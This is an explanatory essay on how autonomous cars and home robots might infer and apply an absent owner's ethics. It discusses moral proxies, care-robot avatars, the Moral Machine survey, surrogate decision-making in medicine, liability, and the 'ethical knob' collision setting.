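# How autonomous machines might learn and apply their owner's ethics when the owner is absent

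## Machines that act while their owner is away

An autonomous machine, such as a driverless car or a household robot, carries out a task without a person directing each step. Most of what these machines do raises no moral question, but some of it does, and occasionally the person the machine works for is not available to answer. One proposal is that the machine should then work out what that person would think is right and do it. Another is that manufacturers or lawmakers should set the same rules for everyone in advance. Much of the debate is about which choices should be handled in which way.

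"Owner" here means the person the machine acts for, whether or not that person legally owns it. Someone who leases a car counts as its owner, and so does a patient who borrows a robot from a hospital.

### Three kinds of absence

An owner is absent whenever he or she cannot decide in time, and distance is only one reason. In the simplest case, the owner cannot be reached because he or she is on a plane, for example, or somewhere without a phone signal. The machine can keep trying to make contact, and it may not have to guess if the decision can wait an hour.

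Lack of time is a different problem from the owner's absence, because it can arise even when the owner is sitting in the car. At 80 kilometres an hour, a car covers 100 metres in four and a half seconds, which is hardly enough time to ask a passenger a question, let alone get a considered answer. Sometimes the machine can slow down or stop to give itself time to ask.

An owner may also be unavailable because they are asleep or incapacitated. A sleeping owner can answer once awake, so the machine must first decide whether the matter is worth waking them for. People disagree about that, partly for moral reasons. Nobody can wake an unconscious owner. A delirious or heavily drugged owner may well reply, but the machine cannot rely on an answer that the owner would disown the next day.

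### The motorist and the neighbour

Two cases illustrate the problem. In the first, a car has left its owner at an airport and is driving home empty on a dark road. It is due to collect her child from a music lesson on the way. A motorist standing beside a broken-down vehicle waves at it. The owner is on a plane and can't be reached. Stopping would make the car late for the child, but driving past would leave a stranger out in the cold. The car could also slow down and speak to the motorist, or drive on and report the breakdown. The motorist may be hurt, merely out of fuel, or setting a trap, which some owners would suspect first. The child may be waiting indoors with a teacher or alone on the pavement.

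In the second case, a home robot is tidying the kitchen at two in the morning while its owner sleeps upstairs. A neighbour knocks, crying, and asks to come in. The robot could open the door, talk to her through it, ring the police or wake the owner. Waking the owner will often be right, but the owner may have taken a sleeping pill, and the neighbour, who may be running from someone, would have to wait outside while the robot went upstairs.

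Both cases are somewhat ahead of the machines people have at home. Tesla is a useful marker for cars because it sells to private buyers and has given dates for unsupervised driving. Its customers' cars run a Level 2 system, in which the software steers and brakes while a person supervises. That person remains responsible for the vehicle at all times, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, from August 2026. Even at Level 3 a driver must sit ready to take over, so only a car at Level 4 or 5 could travel empty. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, reported that Tesla now expects to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars in the middle of 2027, after a decade of predicting each year that it would arrive by the "end of next year".

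Tesla also makes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Cybercabs began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. In late October, every Cybercab that left the factory still went into Tesla's own fleet, according to Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. By mid-November, Tesla had opened sales to "select customers", according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). So for now, an empty Cybercab is most likely a taxi between fares, with no private owner whose ethics it could follow.

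Home robots are improving fast but are still unreliable. Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the laboratory's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. According to a Chinese trade report, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), robots running the model moved a hanging mug to a table in 75% of attempts, up from 29% with the earlier model, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from zero. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid sorted parts with 96% success, although *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials.

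General-purpose language models can also control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested such models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in all the plain navigation episodes, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. These figures may date quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, tracked five benchmarks. The share of tasks in which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts rose from 17% to 25% in one year, then to 43% in the next three months.

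Letting a neighbour in takes little dexterity, though. A robot that cannot load a dishwasher could still recognise her, speak to her and release an electronic lock. Robots may well be deciding whom to let into homes before they can do housework competently.

### Collisions and everyday choices

Public discussion of driverless cars has focused on a different kind of choice, modeled on the trolley problem. In this thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a version for cars, a child runs into the road just before a one-lane tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the side of the tunnel and kill its passenger.

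Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, object that such cases are a bad basis for thinking about machines. The scenarios offer only two options, both terrible, with no chance to look for a third. They are also very rare. Etzioni and Etzioni cite US government figures for 2013 of 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At 13,000 miles a year, that is about one injury per century of driving, and only a small part of those injuries can have involved a choice between victims. A machine watching its owner drive would therefore see almost no examples of how she makes such choices.

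Although fatal crashes are rare for any one car, the same rate comes to more than 30,000 deaths over three trillion miles, roughly what Americans drive in a year. Somebody therefore has to think about how cars should behave in collisions. That is a good reason for a common rule, which engineers can test and courts can apply to everyone, but a weak reason to consult each owner. The tunnel dilemma also doesn't arise when the car is empty, because there is no passenger to sacrifice.

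Everyday choices come up far more often and carry lower stakes. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) examines how people judge them. The researchers analysed answers from 274 philosophers, all with at least a master's degree in the subject. Each philosopher read two short stories about drivers. In one, a parent is rushing a child to school when the light ahead turns yellow. The researchers varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether the parent stopped or accelerated, and whether the child arrived on time or missed school because of a minor accident. The other story had the same structure, but with a son driving his disabled mother's cat to the animal hospital and coming to a stop sign. Each story had eight versions, and each philosopher read one randomly chosen version of each story. The philosophers rated the driver's conduct from 1 (not at all acceptable)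 to 10 (completely acceptable), once for themselves and once for society, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

The three variations come from the Agent-Deed-Consequences model, which holds that people judge conduct by the person's character and intentions, whether the act follows the rules, and how things turn out. All three affected the ratings. In the school story, a caring parent who stopped averaged 7.8 and an abusive parent who accelerated 2.9. The abusive parent who stopped averaged 4.7 and the caring parent who accelerated 4.6, so the parent's character affected the ratings about as much as the decision to stop did. In the cat story, the three factors explained very little of the variation in ratings. The researchers left that story out when they re-ran their tests, so the firmest results rest on a single story about a traffic light.

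The researchers had also expected philosophers of different schools to weigh the three factors differently. Those who put duties first, for example, would attend to the deed, and utilitarians to the consequences. They found no significant difference. Failing to find a difference does not establish agreement, and only 37 of the 274 fell into the duty-based group, so the evidence is weaker than co-author Veljko Dubljević suggests when he says of the schools, in NC State's press release *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, that "they all reached the same conclusions". Pflanzer and colleagues saw more variation within the schools than between them. If that holds up, a machine could predict little about how its owner judges a driver at a yellow light from the fact that she is a utilitarian, and would have to learn about her in particular. However, the study collected only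 two ratings from each person, too few to distinguish lasting personal differences from chance.

The ratings are also hard to apply to a machine's decisions. The drivers in the stories were human, and it is not obvious what would correspond to a caring parent in an empty vehicle. The philosophers also knew how each story ended, whereas a car would have to decide whether to stop for a motorist based only on the risks. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge both points.

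### Hard and soft ethics

Some everyday choices are not the owner's to make. The press release's examples of low-stakes decisions, driving five miles over the speed limit and rolling through a stop sign, are minor but illegal.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, writing about the governance of digital technology, distinguishes hard ethics from soft ethics. Hard ethics is the morality that shapes the law, while soft ethics concerns what one ought to do beyond complying with the law. For machines with owners, hard ethics comes to mean the law and the shared moral rules behind it, which the machine must follow whatever the owner thinks. Soft ethics covers the moral choices that law and shared rules leave to the individual.

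Etzioni and Etzioni make nearly the same distinction without using Floridi's terms. A car must come to a full stop at a stop sign, and neither the car nor its owner needs to deliberate because society has already made that decision collectively. Each person decides whether to pick up a hitchhiker, help stranded motorists, lend the car to a friend or buy the less polluting fuel. Many decisions combine collective rules with personal choice. The law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians in many circumstances, but a driver with a strong sense of respect for others will keep well clear of them, while another goes right up to the legal limit. On this view, the owner's ethics would determine how much the car does beyond what the law requires, but could not let it do less.

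Whether helping the motorist on the dark road is up to the owner can depend on the facts. If he has run out of fuel, helping him is a kindness the owner may choose not to offer. But if he is bleeding, most people would think it plainly wrong to drive on, whatever the owner's habits, and in some countries it is also illegal.

### What the machine would need to know

Within soft ethics, the machine needs an estimate of its owner's ethical preferences. An ethical preference is a person's leaning about what one ought to do in a choice with moral stakes, which makes it different from a taste. For example, an owner can easily have both a taste for a quiet house at night and an ethical preference against turning away someone in distress.

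Evidence about such preferences comes in several forms, which may disagree. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. A stated preference is one that the person gives in answer to a question or an imagined case. The philosophers' ratings of the parent at the traffic light only loosely resemble stated preferences, because the philosophers were judging a stranger's conduct and nobody asked them what they would want their own car to do. An endorsed preference is one that the person has thought over and stands by. If the person also intends to keep to it, it is a commitment. An ethical profile, a machine-readable record of one person's ethical preferences, could draw on any of these.

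Suppose that the owner of the empty car has driven past stranded motorists on three occasions. Her revealed preference is to keep going, but she says that people ought to stop. She is not necessarily a hypocrite. She may have driven past because she was alone at night and afraid, and she may have decided since then, after some thought, that she wants to be a person who helps when it is safe to. A machine that copied her driving record would be just as cautious, even though the car is empty and her reason for caution no longer applies.

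## Why a machine might follow its owner's ethics

The argument for letting a machine act on its owner's ethics has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whatever a machine does in a morally loaded situation, its conduct embodies some moral stance.
2. Where law and shared moral rules are silent, that stance should be the one held by the person for whom the machine acts.
3. The machine can know that person's stance well enough.
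4. So the machine should follow it.

The premise that a machine can know its owner's stance is largely empirical. The other two premises are philosophical, and people have argued against both.

### No neutral setting

In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, the philosopher Jason Millar (2015) argues against technological neutrality, the common view that only people are open to moral judgement and devices are mere tools. His main example is an implanted defibrillator, which monitors the heart and shocks it when the rhythm becomes dangerous. He describes Jane, a fictional patient based on real patients' accounts. The device shocks her repeatedly during a meeting at work while she is conscious, and her doctors tell her afterwards that it worked perfectly. When the device is on, it carries out a decision to try to save her, and when it is off, it carries out a decision to let her die if her heart fails.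 Jane may have firm views about which she wants, so Millar thinks designers have an ethical duty to provide an on/off switch.

Millar calls such a device a moral proxy, borrowing the term for a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot make them. His argument does not require the defibrillator to have a mind, because its setting determines what a human proxy would otherwise have to decide.

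The idea applies less easily to cars. A car whose engineers never thought about stranded motorists will drive past them, and it seems odd to call that a moral stance. But once somebody has noticed the problem, leaving the software unchanged becomes a choice. The engineers can't avoid choosing by having the machine do nothing, because a robot that stands still in the kitchen leaves the neighbour outside.

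Designers might hope to keep their own opinions out of a machine by programming it with an established moral theory. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) formally modelled three approaches: utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect but not as a means. The models gave conflicting answers to a dilemma involving a drone. The researchers also had to make subjective choices in building each model, which formal notation made easier to find but did not remove.

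A medical example shows how much can depend on one such choice. In *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn describes software by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics. It scores each action from −2 to +2 on respect for the patient's autonomy, avoidance of harm, and benefit to the patient. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, and the likely complications are not too serious. Accepting the refusal scores +2, −1 and −1, while continuing to press the patient scores −1, +1 and +1. The programmer can't work out from these scores how much weight each duty should get. If the three duties count equally, pressing the patient scores higher, by 1 to 0. If autonomy counts one and a half times as much as each other duty, accepting the refusal scores higher, by 1 to 0.5.

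The first premise therefore looks sound, at least for situations that somebody has foreseen. It is also modest, because it doesn't specify whose weights the machine should use.

### The argument from medicine

Millar argues for following the owner's ethics by comparing passengers to patients. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he describes the tunnel dilemma as an end-of-life decision for the passenger. Doctors leave such decisions to the patient, and medical ethics condemns imposing an answer as paternalism, however expert the doctor. Millar argues that engineers do the same to passengers when they fix the car's response in advance, and that being able to build the car gives them no authority over the passenger's deepest moral choices.

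The analogy works well for a passenger who would rather die than kill a child, but badly for one who would rather live. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, whereas the second passenger would be choosing somebody else's death. Millar treats both preferences as reasonable, but many people would say that the second is not a private matter because the child's interests are at stake.

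The analogy fits the two everyday cases better. If the empty car stops for the motorist, the owner gives up some of her time, the use of her car and perhaps some peace of mind about her child. If the robot opens the door, the neighbour enters her home. People normally decide for themselves how much of such things to give to others. The owner's authority seems to come from this, not merely from her having a moral opinion, since the motorist has moral opinions too. So the second premise is strongest when the machine is deciding how generous to be with what belongs to the owner, and weakest when its choice would burden somebody else.

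Millar proposes a test of proportion to limit which decisions cars should consult people about. The test again comes from medicine, where doctors assume consent to minor procedures and seek it for serious ones. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* likewise ties the need for user input to hard moral cases. On that test, many everyday choices might be too small to bother the owner with, and the designers could settle them. But the limit exists because asking takes effort and slows down design, so a machine that learned its owner's preferences without constant questions would make it easier to respect them in small matters.

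### The care robot as moral avatar

Misselhorn develops a similar idea for robots that look after frail people at home. She calls such a robot a moral avatar, meaning a representation or extension of the user's moral character. A user who worries about her health would probably like the robot to check on her if it finds her sitting motionless, but one who prizes her independence might find that irritating. They could also disagree about whether the robot should send medical readings to a hospital.

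Designers would first interview older people to find out which values matter to them in care. Misselhorn's framework is the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which lists what human beings need to flourish, such as health, bodily integrity and the chance to form their own idea of a good life. The list of values would be the same for every user. The robot would then present its user with scenarios in which these values conflict and build a profile of how much weight she gives each one. It would apply the profile to new situations and revise it as she comments on its decisions.

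Misselhorn prefers this to the Andersons' method because they took their answers from ethics experts. Their software learned a rule from four cases and then judged the other 14 possible cases correctly, by the experts' standard. Misselhorn doubts that experts have the authority to make binding moral decisions for other people. She relies on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that careful, rational people will go on disagreeing about ethics because the evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague, and people's experiences lead them to weigh the same considerations differently. She infers that people have a moral right to make their own moral decisions, and adds that this right has special weight when the person in care is the one mainly affected. Decisions about the motorist and the neighbour don't mainly affect the owner, so Misselhorn's argument gives the owner less authority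 over them than over decisions about her own pills.

Misselhorn also has doubts about the avatar. It can misjudge its user, and its reasoning may be hard to follow, so the user must be able to overrule it at any time. It could leave old people more isolated if it replaced a caregiver who was their only visitor. Learning from scenarios is cumbersome, but learning by watching users might violate the privacy they value. The avatar suits only people who are physically frail but mentally unimpaired.

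Two of these points matter a great deal when the owner is absent. An owner who is asleep or on a plane cannot use an override, so the machine has to guess without the main protection against a wrong guess. The restriction to mentally unimpaired users also excludes people with advanced dementia, whose absence is the most lasting. This leaves owners who are temporarily absent, have trained the machine, and can later review what it did and correct it for next time.

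### The maker and the public

The maker could instead decide which ethics the machine follows. A single policy is easier to test than a million individual ones, and people know whom to complain to. The maker has to make some of these decisions in any case. Even with a moral avatar, somebody must choose the list of values, write the scenarios and decide what the avatar does before the user has answered any of them. But a company also has products to sell, which may influence its decisions, and its customers did not choose it for its moral judgement.

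A maker could try to avoid that charge by adopting society's average view. The best-known attempt to measure one is the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people played, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. Each session showed 13 accidents in which a car could either stay on course or swerve, and the player clicked on the preferable outcome. The designers didn't let the car brake in time, because they wanted people to face the dilemma.

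The accidents varied in nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much it changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the scene. Young characters' chance of being spared was 0.49 higher than old characters', so players spared the young about three times in four when a scene set the two against each other. The three strongest preferences were for saving the young over the old, humans over pets, and more lives over fewer.

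Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which is largely Latin American. A manufacturer that sells worldwide therefore has no single average to use. Knowing a player's age, sex, income, education, politics and religion did not help much either, since these made little difference to any of the nine preferences among the 492,921 players who gave their details. Individuals still disagreed. Even when the choice was between young and old, about a quarter of choices spared the old, although other features of the scene will explain some of those.

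The players were volunteers who had come across the game online. Bonnemains and colleagues also object to its design, because it sorts people into categories such as athletic or obese and so pushes players to choose on that basis. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can refuse to discriminate. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in Britain and the United States to one of two versions of a survey. In the version that forced a choice between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. The other version added an option to treat both equally, and 97.9% took it. People may have preferred that option only because it did not mention killing, so in a second study the third option was a car that decides whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%)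 and status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

The Moral Machine's designers replied that the two methods measure different things. Their players chose between particular outcomes, whereas Bigman and Gray asked about general policies, one factor at a time. That is a fair point, but it doesn't make the average a good guide for machines, because if society appears to favour women under one method and equality under the other, somebody still has to decide which result to use. Awad and colleagues themselves say that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy. They point out that a German ethics commission had ruled out distinctions by age, which conflicts with their players' wish to spare children.

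The game also covers only unavoidable deaths, so it doesn't show whether a particular woman would want her car to stop on a dark road.

### If the owner is wrong

Perhaps a machine should do what is actually right rather than follow its owner or the public. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, an owner can be wrong about ethics just as she can be wrong about geography, and it is not obvious why her machine should act on her mistaken views.

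Subjectivists hold that right and wrong depend on people's attitudes. On a simple version of this view, an owner who sincerely approves of her car driving past a stranded motorist speaks truly when she calls it acceptable. She can still be wrong about the facts, such as how cold it is outside, and about what she would approve of after thinking it over. A subjectivist therefore has reason to want the car to follow her commitments rather than her habits. But subjectivism alone gives the car no reason to follow the owner over the manufacturer or the motorist, whose moral judgments are just as true for them. A subjectivist who singles out the owner must add a further value, such as letting people run their own lives, and cannot claim that everyone is bound to share it.

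One way a moral realist can defend following the owner's ethics is to argue that nobody has a dependable method of finding out who is right. A company that programs "the moral truth" into its cars will in practice program the beliefs of its staff. Rawls's account of disagreement supports this argument. As Misselhorn notes, Rawls was not a sceptic. He thought moral judgements could be right or wrong and that reasonable people would still differ.

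The other answer is that people have a right to make certain decisions even when they make them badly. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's 1981 article *A Right to Do Wrong* defends this idea. A rich man who spends everything on racehorses and gives nothing to charity may be acting wrongly, but other people have no right to take his money and give it away. It would be just as presumptuous for a car to make its owner generous against her will.

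This answer is incomplete, however, because a right against interference is not a right to assistance, and a machine that acts on its owner's mistaken view is assisting her. A human chauffeur could refuse to drive past the motorist as a matter of conscience. A car has no conscience to protect, but its designers do, and they may decline to build a machine that can do certain things. If they do decline, they should say so before they sell it, so the owner knows which of her views it will not follow.

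If machines become better than their owners at moral reasoning, the realist argument from doubt about who is right would gradually weaken, but the argument from the owner's right to decide would remain. A realist could still want the machine to argue with its owner when she is there to answer, and to follow her wishes when she is absent.

### An estimate is not a decision

The most awkward objection to the proposal comes from the very reasons for respecting owners. Millar holds that "it is in the choosing that we maintain our personal autonomy". A machine that works out what its owner would choose has not let her choose anything. In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar goes further and calls it paternalistic to exclude a passenger from the decision even if the car's programming happens to match his preferences. By that standard, a machine could wrong its owner even if it inferred her choice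 perfectly.

*Breaching the Future* (Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues, 2019) describes how two discussion groups reacted to stories about Donald, who lives in a highly automated home. In one story, the house has his old car recycled and replaced with an electric one without asking him, to reduce the household's carbon footprint. The 32 participants were university staff and visitors to a technology festival. They were keen on automation at first and dismissed many of the problems as technical faults that somebody would fix. Their doubts grew when they imagined living in such a house. One man wanted to know whose idea the new car was, and whether the motive was to sell cars. A woman said "You would not like that kind of autonomy" and compared it to a scheme that forces the latest model on people who are fond of their old one.

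The researchers did not measure how many people disliked the system, and the groups were small and unusually interested in technology. The story is also a poor test of inferred ethics, because the house pursues its own environmental goal and overrules Donald's values. In an early draft, he thinks environmentalism is superstition, so a house that had inferred his values correctly would have left his car alone.

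In the same discussions, however, one participant said of automatic windows that if they opened when he would have opened them, "then great, why not". He objected only to a house that followed someone else's idea of too hot. So some people may accept a machine that anticipates their wishes in small matters but object to one that disposes of their car. Nilsson and colleagues found that participants wanted the system to explain what it was about to do, why, and on whose behalf, before or while it acted. An absent owner cannot hear that explanation in time, but she could agree beforehand to the kinds of decisions the machine may make and read its reasons afterwards.

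Prior agreement partly answers the objection. Misselhorn argues that a moral avatar takes no decision away from its user, because it decides only where the user could not have. She also values the training scenarios because working through them exercises the user's own moral judgement. An owner who has considered a case like the motorist's and told the car what to do has made a decision that the car then applies, whereas an owner whose car has only studied her driving has not. If choosing is what matters, whether the same action respects an owner or bypasses her depends on how the car learned what to do.

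### Substituted judgment in medicine

Hospitals have long treated patients who cannot decide for themselves. Under substituted judgment, a proxy, usually a close relative, tries to make the decision the patient would have made. The usual alternative is to do what is best for the patient, which is often the only option when nobody knows what she would have wanted. Millar describes the ideal proxy as a conduit who passes on the patient's wishes and adds nothing. Relatives find this hard because they have their own wishes and don't fully know the patient's.

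Proxies are also not very accurate. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that asked patients to make hypothetical medical choices and their proxies to predict them. Across 2,595 patient-proxy pairs, the proxies were right 68% of the time, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time. Proxies chosen by the patient did no better, nor did those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

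These figures give only limited support to the case for machines. Society tolerates a proxy who is wrong about a third of the time because a doctor must do something and an unconscious patient cannot be asked. The car on the dark road can often call for help or speak to the motorist instead. Many patients also want their relatives to decide because they are family, regardless of how accurately they predict the patient's wishes, and this reason does not apply to a car.

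Some ethicists think software could better predict what patients want. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar patients say they want. Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggested training a language model on the individual's own writings, records and past decisions. They argued that such a tool is feasible and desirable, but did not test its accuracy. Both proposals face the objection that a prediction can be correct for reasons the patient would reject. For example, a woman may refuse a ventilator because of her faith, while a program predicts the refusal from her age and postcode. The personalised version is less exposed to this objection because it can draw on reasons the patient has given.

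Such a predictor would normally advise a relative or a doctor, who could ignore it. The robot in the kitchen would have to act on its own prediction, with nobody there to notice a mistake.

### Who answers for a wrong guess

Suppose the car drives past the motorist because its owner has always done so. The motorist spends two hours in the cold and ends up in hospital. When the owner lands, she is appalled, because she would have wanted the car to stop. The car cannot be to blame. Misselhorn argues that such machines process moral information but lack consciousness, free will and the other capacities that responsibility requires.

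The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn after leaving the factory create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot fairly be blamed for actions they can no longer predict. An ethical profile might seem to widen the gap, because neither the owner, who supplied the evidence, nor the maker, who supplied the method, chose the result.

But the maker and the owner both made earlier choices. The maker decided how much evidence the car needs before it acts on an estimate, and what it does when it has too little. If three drives past a stranded motorist were enough evidence for the car to act on, the maker is at fault, because they could have foreseen that people sometimes drive past out of fear. The owner's responsibility depends on what she knew and could have changed. She is partly responsible if the car showed her its conclusion and she confirmed it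 without reading it, but hardly responsible if she had no idea that it was drawing moral conclusions from her driving.

A well-designed machine may wrongly guess what its owner would want without anyone being at fault, just as a daughter may think hard about what her unconscious father would want and still get it wrong. If the machine is a car and its wrong guess injures a motorist, the owner may still feel that she should visit the motorist in hospital because the car is hers. Legal liability is a separate matter, because the law can make someone pay for harm without finding that anyone acted badly.

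If the guess had been right and she would have left him there, she would be more responsible, especially if she had told the car to behave that way. The maker would still be partly responsible, because it decided to sell a car that drives past people when its owner would.

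## Where the owner's ethics gives way to law and other people

An owner's ethics can be harmful as well as mistaken. If a man always speeds past the local school, a car that has learned to drive from him might do the same with no one in it. Etzioni and Etzioni consider this objection to letting machines follow their owners' ethics. They answer that the objection is wrong about which choices are up to the owner, since speeding is not one of them.

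### What the law leaves open

Etzioni and Etzioni distinguish choices settled by law from personal choices, and argue that the choices left to individuals are the ones society has judged not to be significantly harmful. On their account, a machine that obeys the law, and consults its owner's values only where the law leaves the choice open, could therefore do little damage however unpleasant its owner was. If a permitted choice turned out to be dangerous, lawmakers could regulate it.

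This deals with the school, and the machine doesn't have to judge its owner's character. But it assumes that lawmakers have considered the harm in anything they haven't banned, and often they haven't. No legislature decided that an empty car may circle the block for two hours to save its owner a parking fee, because until recently no car could. One car doing this is a nuisance, but ten thousand could bring a city centre to a halt. The law may eventually address this, but until then the cars will follow their owners' preferences.

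Lawmakers also leave harmful choices legal for other reasons. In much of the English-speaking world, a passer-by has no general legal duty to rescue a stranger. Legislators there may believe that leaving a man to bleed is harmful, but worry about personal liberty or about how a court would decide which of forty passers-by to punish.

Collisions are another example. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, recalls a case that the German jurist Josef Kohler invented in 1915. A driver can no longer stop but can still steer, and will kill someone whichever way he turns. Kohler asked whether a court should punish him and answered "certainly not". Kirchmair points out that this question concerns blaming one person after the event for a split-second act. Kohler's answer doesn't settle what the law should allow when an engineer, or an owner using a settings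 menu, makes the decision calmly months ahead.

Etzioni and Etzioni say that society makes its rulings "rightly or wrongly", so their reply shows at most that the owner is entitled to choose, not that nobody will suffer from the choice.

The reply is weakest for choices that mix law and personal values, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian beyond the legal minimum. Etzioni and Etzioni would let the owner's values settle this, but the pedestrian bears most of the risk of a narrow gap, and nobody has consulted her. Such choices are also very common. In The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of the driving-software company Mobileye, says that the trade-off between safety and speed affects 99% of the moral questions about autonomous vehicles.

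An owner can reasonably tell her car to give pedestrians more room than the law requires, because she is the one who accepts a slower journey. If she tells it to pass as close to them as the law allows, she saves a few seconds by putting them at greater risk. The second instruction needs a better justification than the first, even though both are legal.

### The ethical knob

Owners could have a say in collisions through an ethics setting, a control that fixes in advance how a machine weighs different people's interests. The best-developed proposal is *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017). In its simplest form, the knob has three positions. An altruistic car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, an egoistic car always does the reverse, and an impartial car counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. A passenger could change the setting from trip to trip,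 for instance when a child is on board.

Real emergencies involve risks, not certain deaths, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. Its position, *x*, is the weight of the passenger's life, from 0 to 1. The weight of a third party's life is *y* = 1 − *x*. The car calculates the expected harm of each action by multiplying the probability that it kills the person it endangers by the weight of that person's life. The car then takes the action with the lower expected harm.

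Suppose swerving endangers only the passenger and going straight endangers only a pedestrian. The table gives the results for several settings, including two extreme ones that Contissa and colleagues discuss.

| Weight of passenger | Weight of pedestrian | Risk to passenger if car swerves | Risk to pedestrian if car goes straight | Cost of swerving | Cost of going straight | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
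| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.095 | 0.05 | Goes straight |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.0198 | 0.01 | Goes straight |

In the first row, the passenger counts for one and a half times as much as the pedestrian, and the car still swerves because the pedestrian is in much greater danger. When the pedestrian's risk falls to 0.7, the same setting sends the car straight on, although an impartial car would swerve. In general, if swerving carries a risk *p* to the passenger and going straight carries a risk *q* to the pedestrian, the car swerves whenever *x* is less than *q*/(*p* + *q*). With risks of 0.5 and 0.7, the threshold is about 0.58, so turning the knob from 0.57 to 0.6 would reverse the outcome, though few people could say which number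 expresses their ethics.

In the last row, the car kills the pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death, so in 98 cases out of 100 a swerve would have killed nobody. Contissa and colleagues doubt that a legal system would accept this behaviour, and they leave it to regulators and courts to limit how selfish a setting may be.

The maker must also decide how the car compares risks to several people, because the knob doesn't let the passenger choose this. Contissa and colleagues multiply the cost by the number of people in danger. With four passengers and two pedestrians, the costs in the first row become 1.2 for swerving and 0.72 for going straight, so the car now goes straight. Another method, inspired by Rawls, minimizes the risk to whoever would be worst off. Suppose that going straight gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by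 a 0.6 chance. Adding up the risks favors going straight, with 0.9 expected deaths against 1.8 for swerving. The Rawlsian car swerves, because the highest risk to any one person is then 0.6 instead of 0.9. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since someone who didn't know which of the four people she would be would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car went straight and a 45% chance if it swerved.

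In *A genetic approach to the ethical knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) simulated a later version in which the car, rather than the passenger, set the number. The car learned its setting from experience of collisions, using neural networks improved by an evolutionary procedure. The aim was a compromise between the passengers' ethical preferences and social values. That brings other people's interests into the setting, but somebody must still decide how much the social values count.

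### Who is liable

Contissa and colleagues think the knob would solve a legal problem. They compare three emergencies in which a car must either stay on course and hit one or more pedestrians or swerve and harm someone else. The choice is between several pedestrians and one passer-by, between one pedestrian and the car's passenger, or between several pedestrians and the passenger.

They argue that a human driver who did not create the danger could stay on course in all three without punishment. If swerving would kill a passer-by, the driver can appeal to the difference between killing someone and letting others die. If swerving would kill the driver, he can plead necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape a grave danger they did not create.

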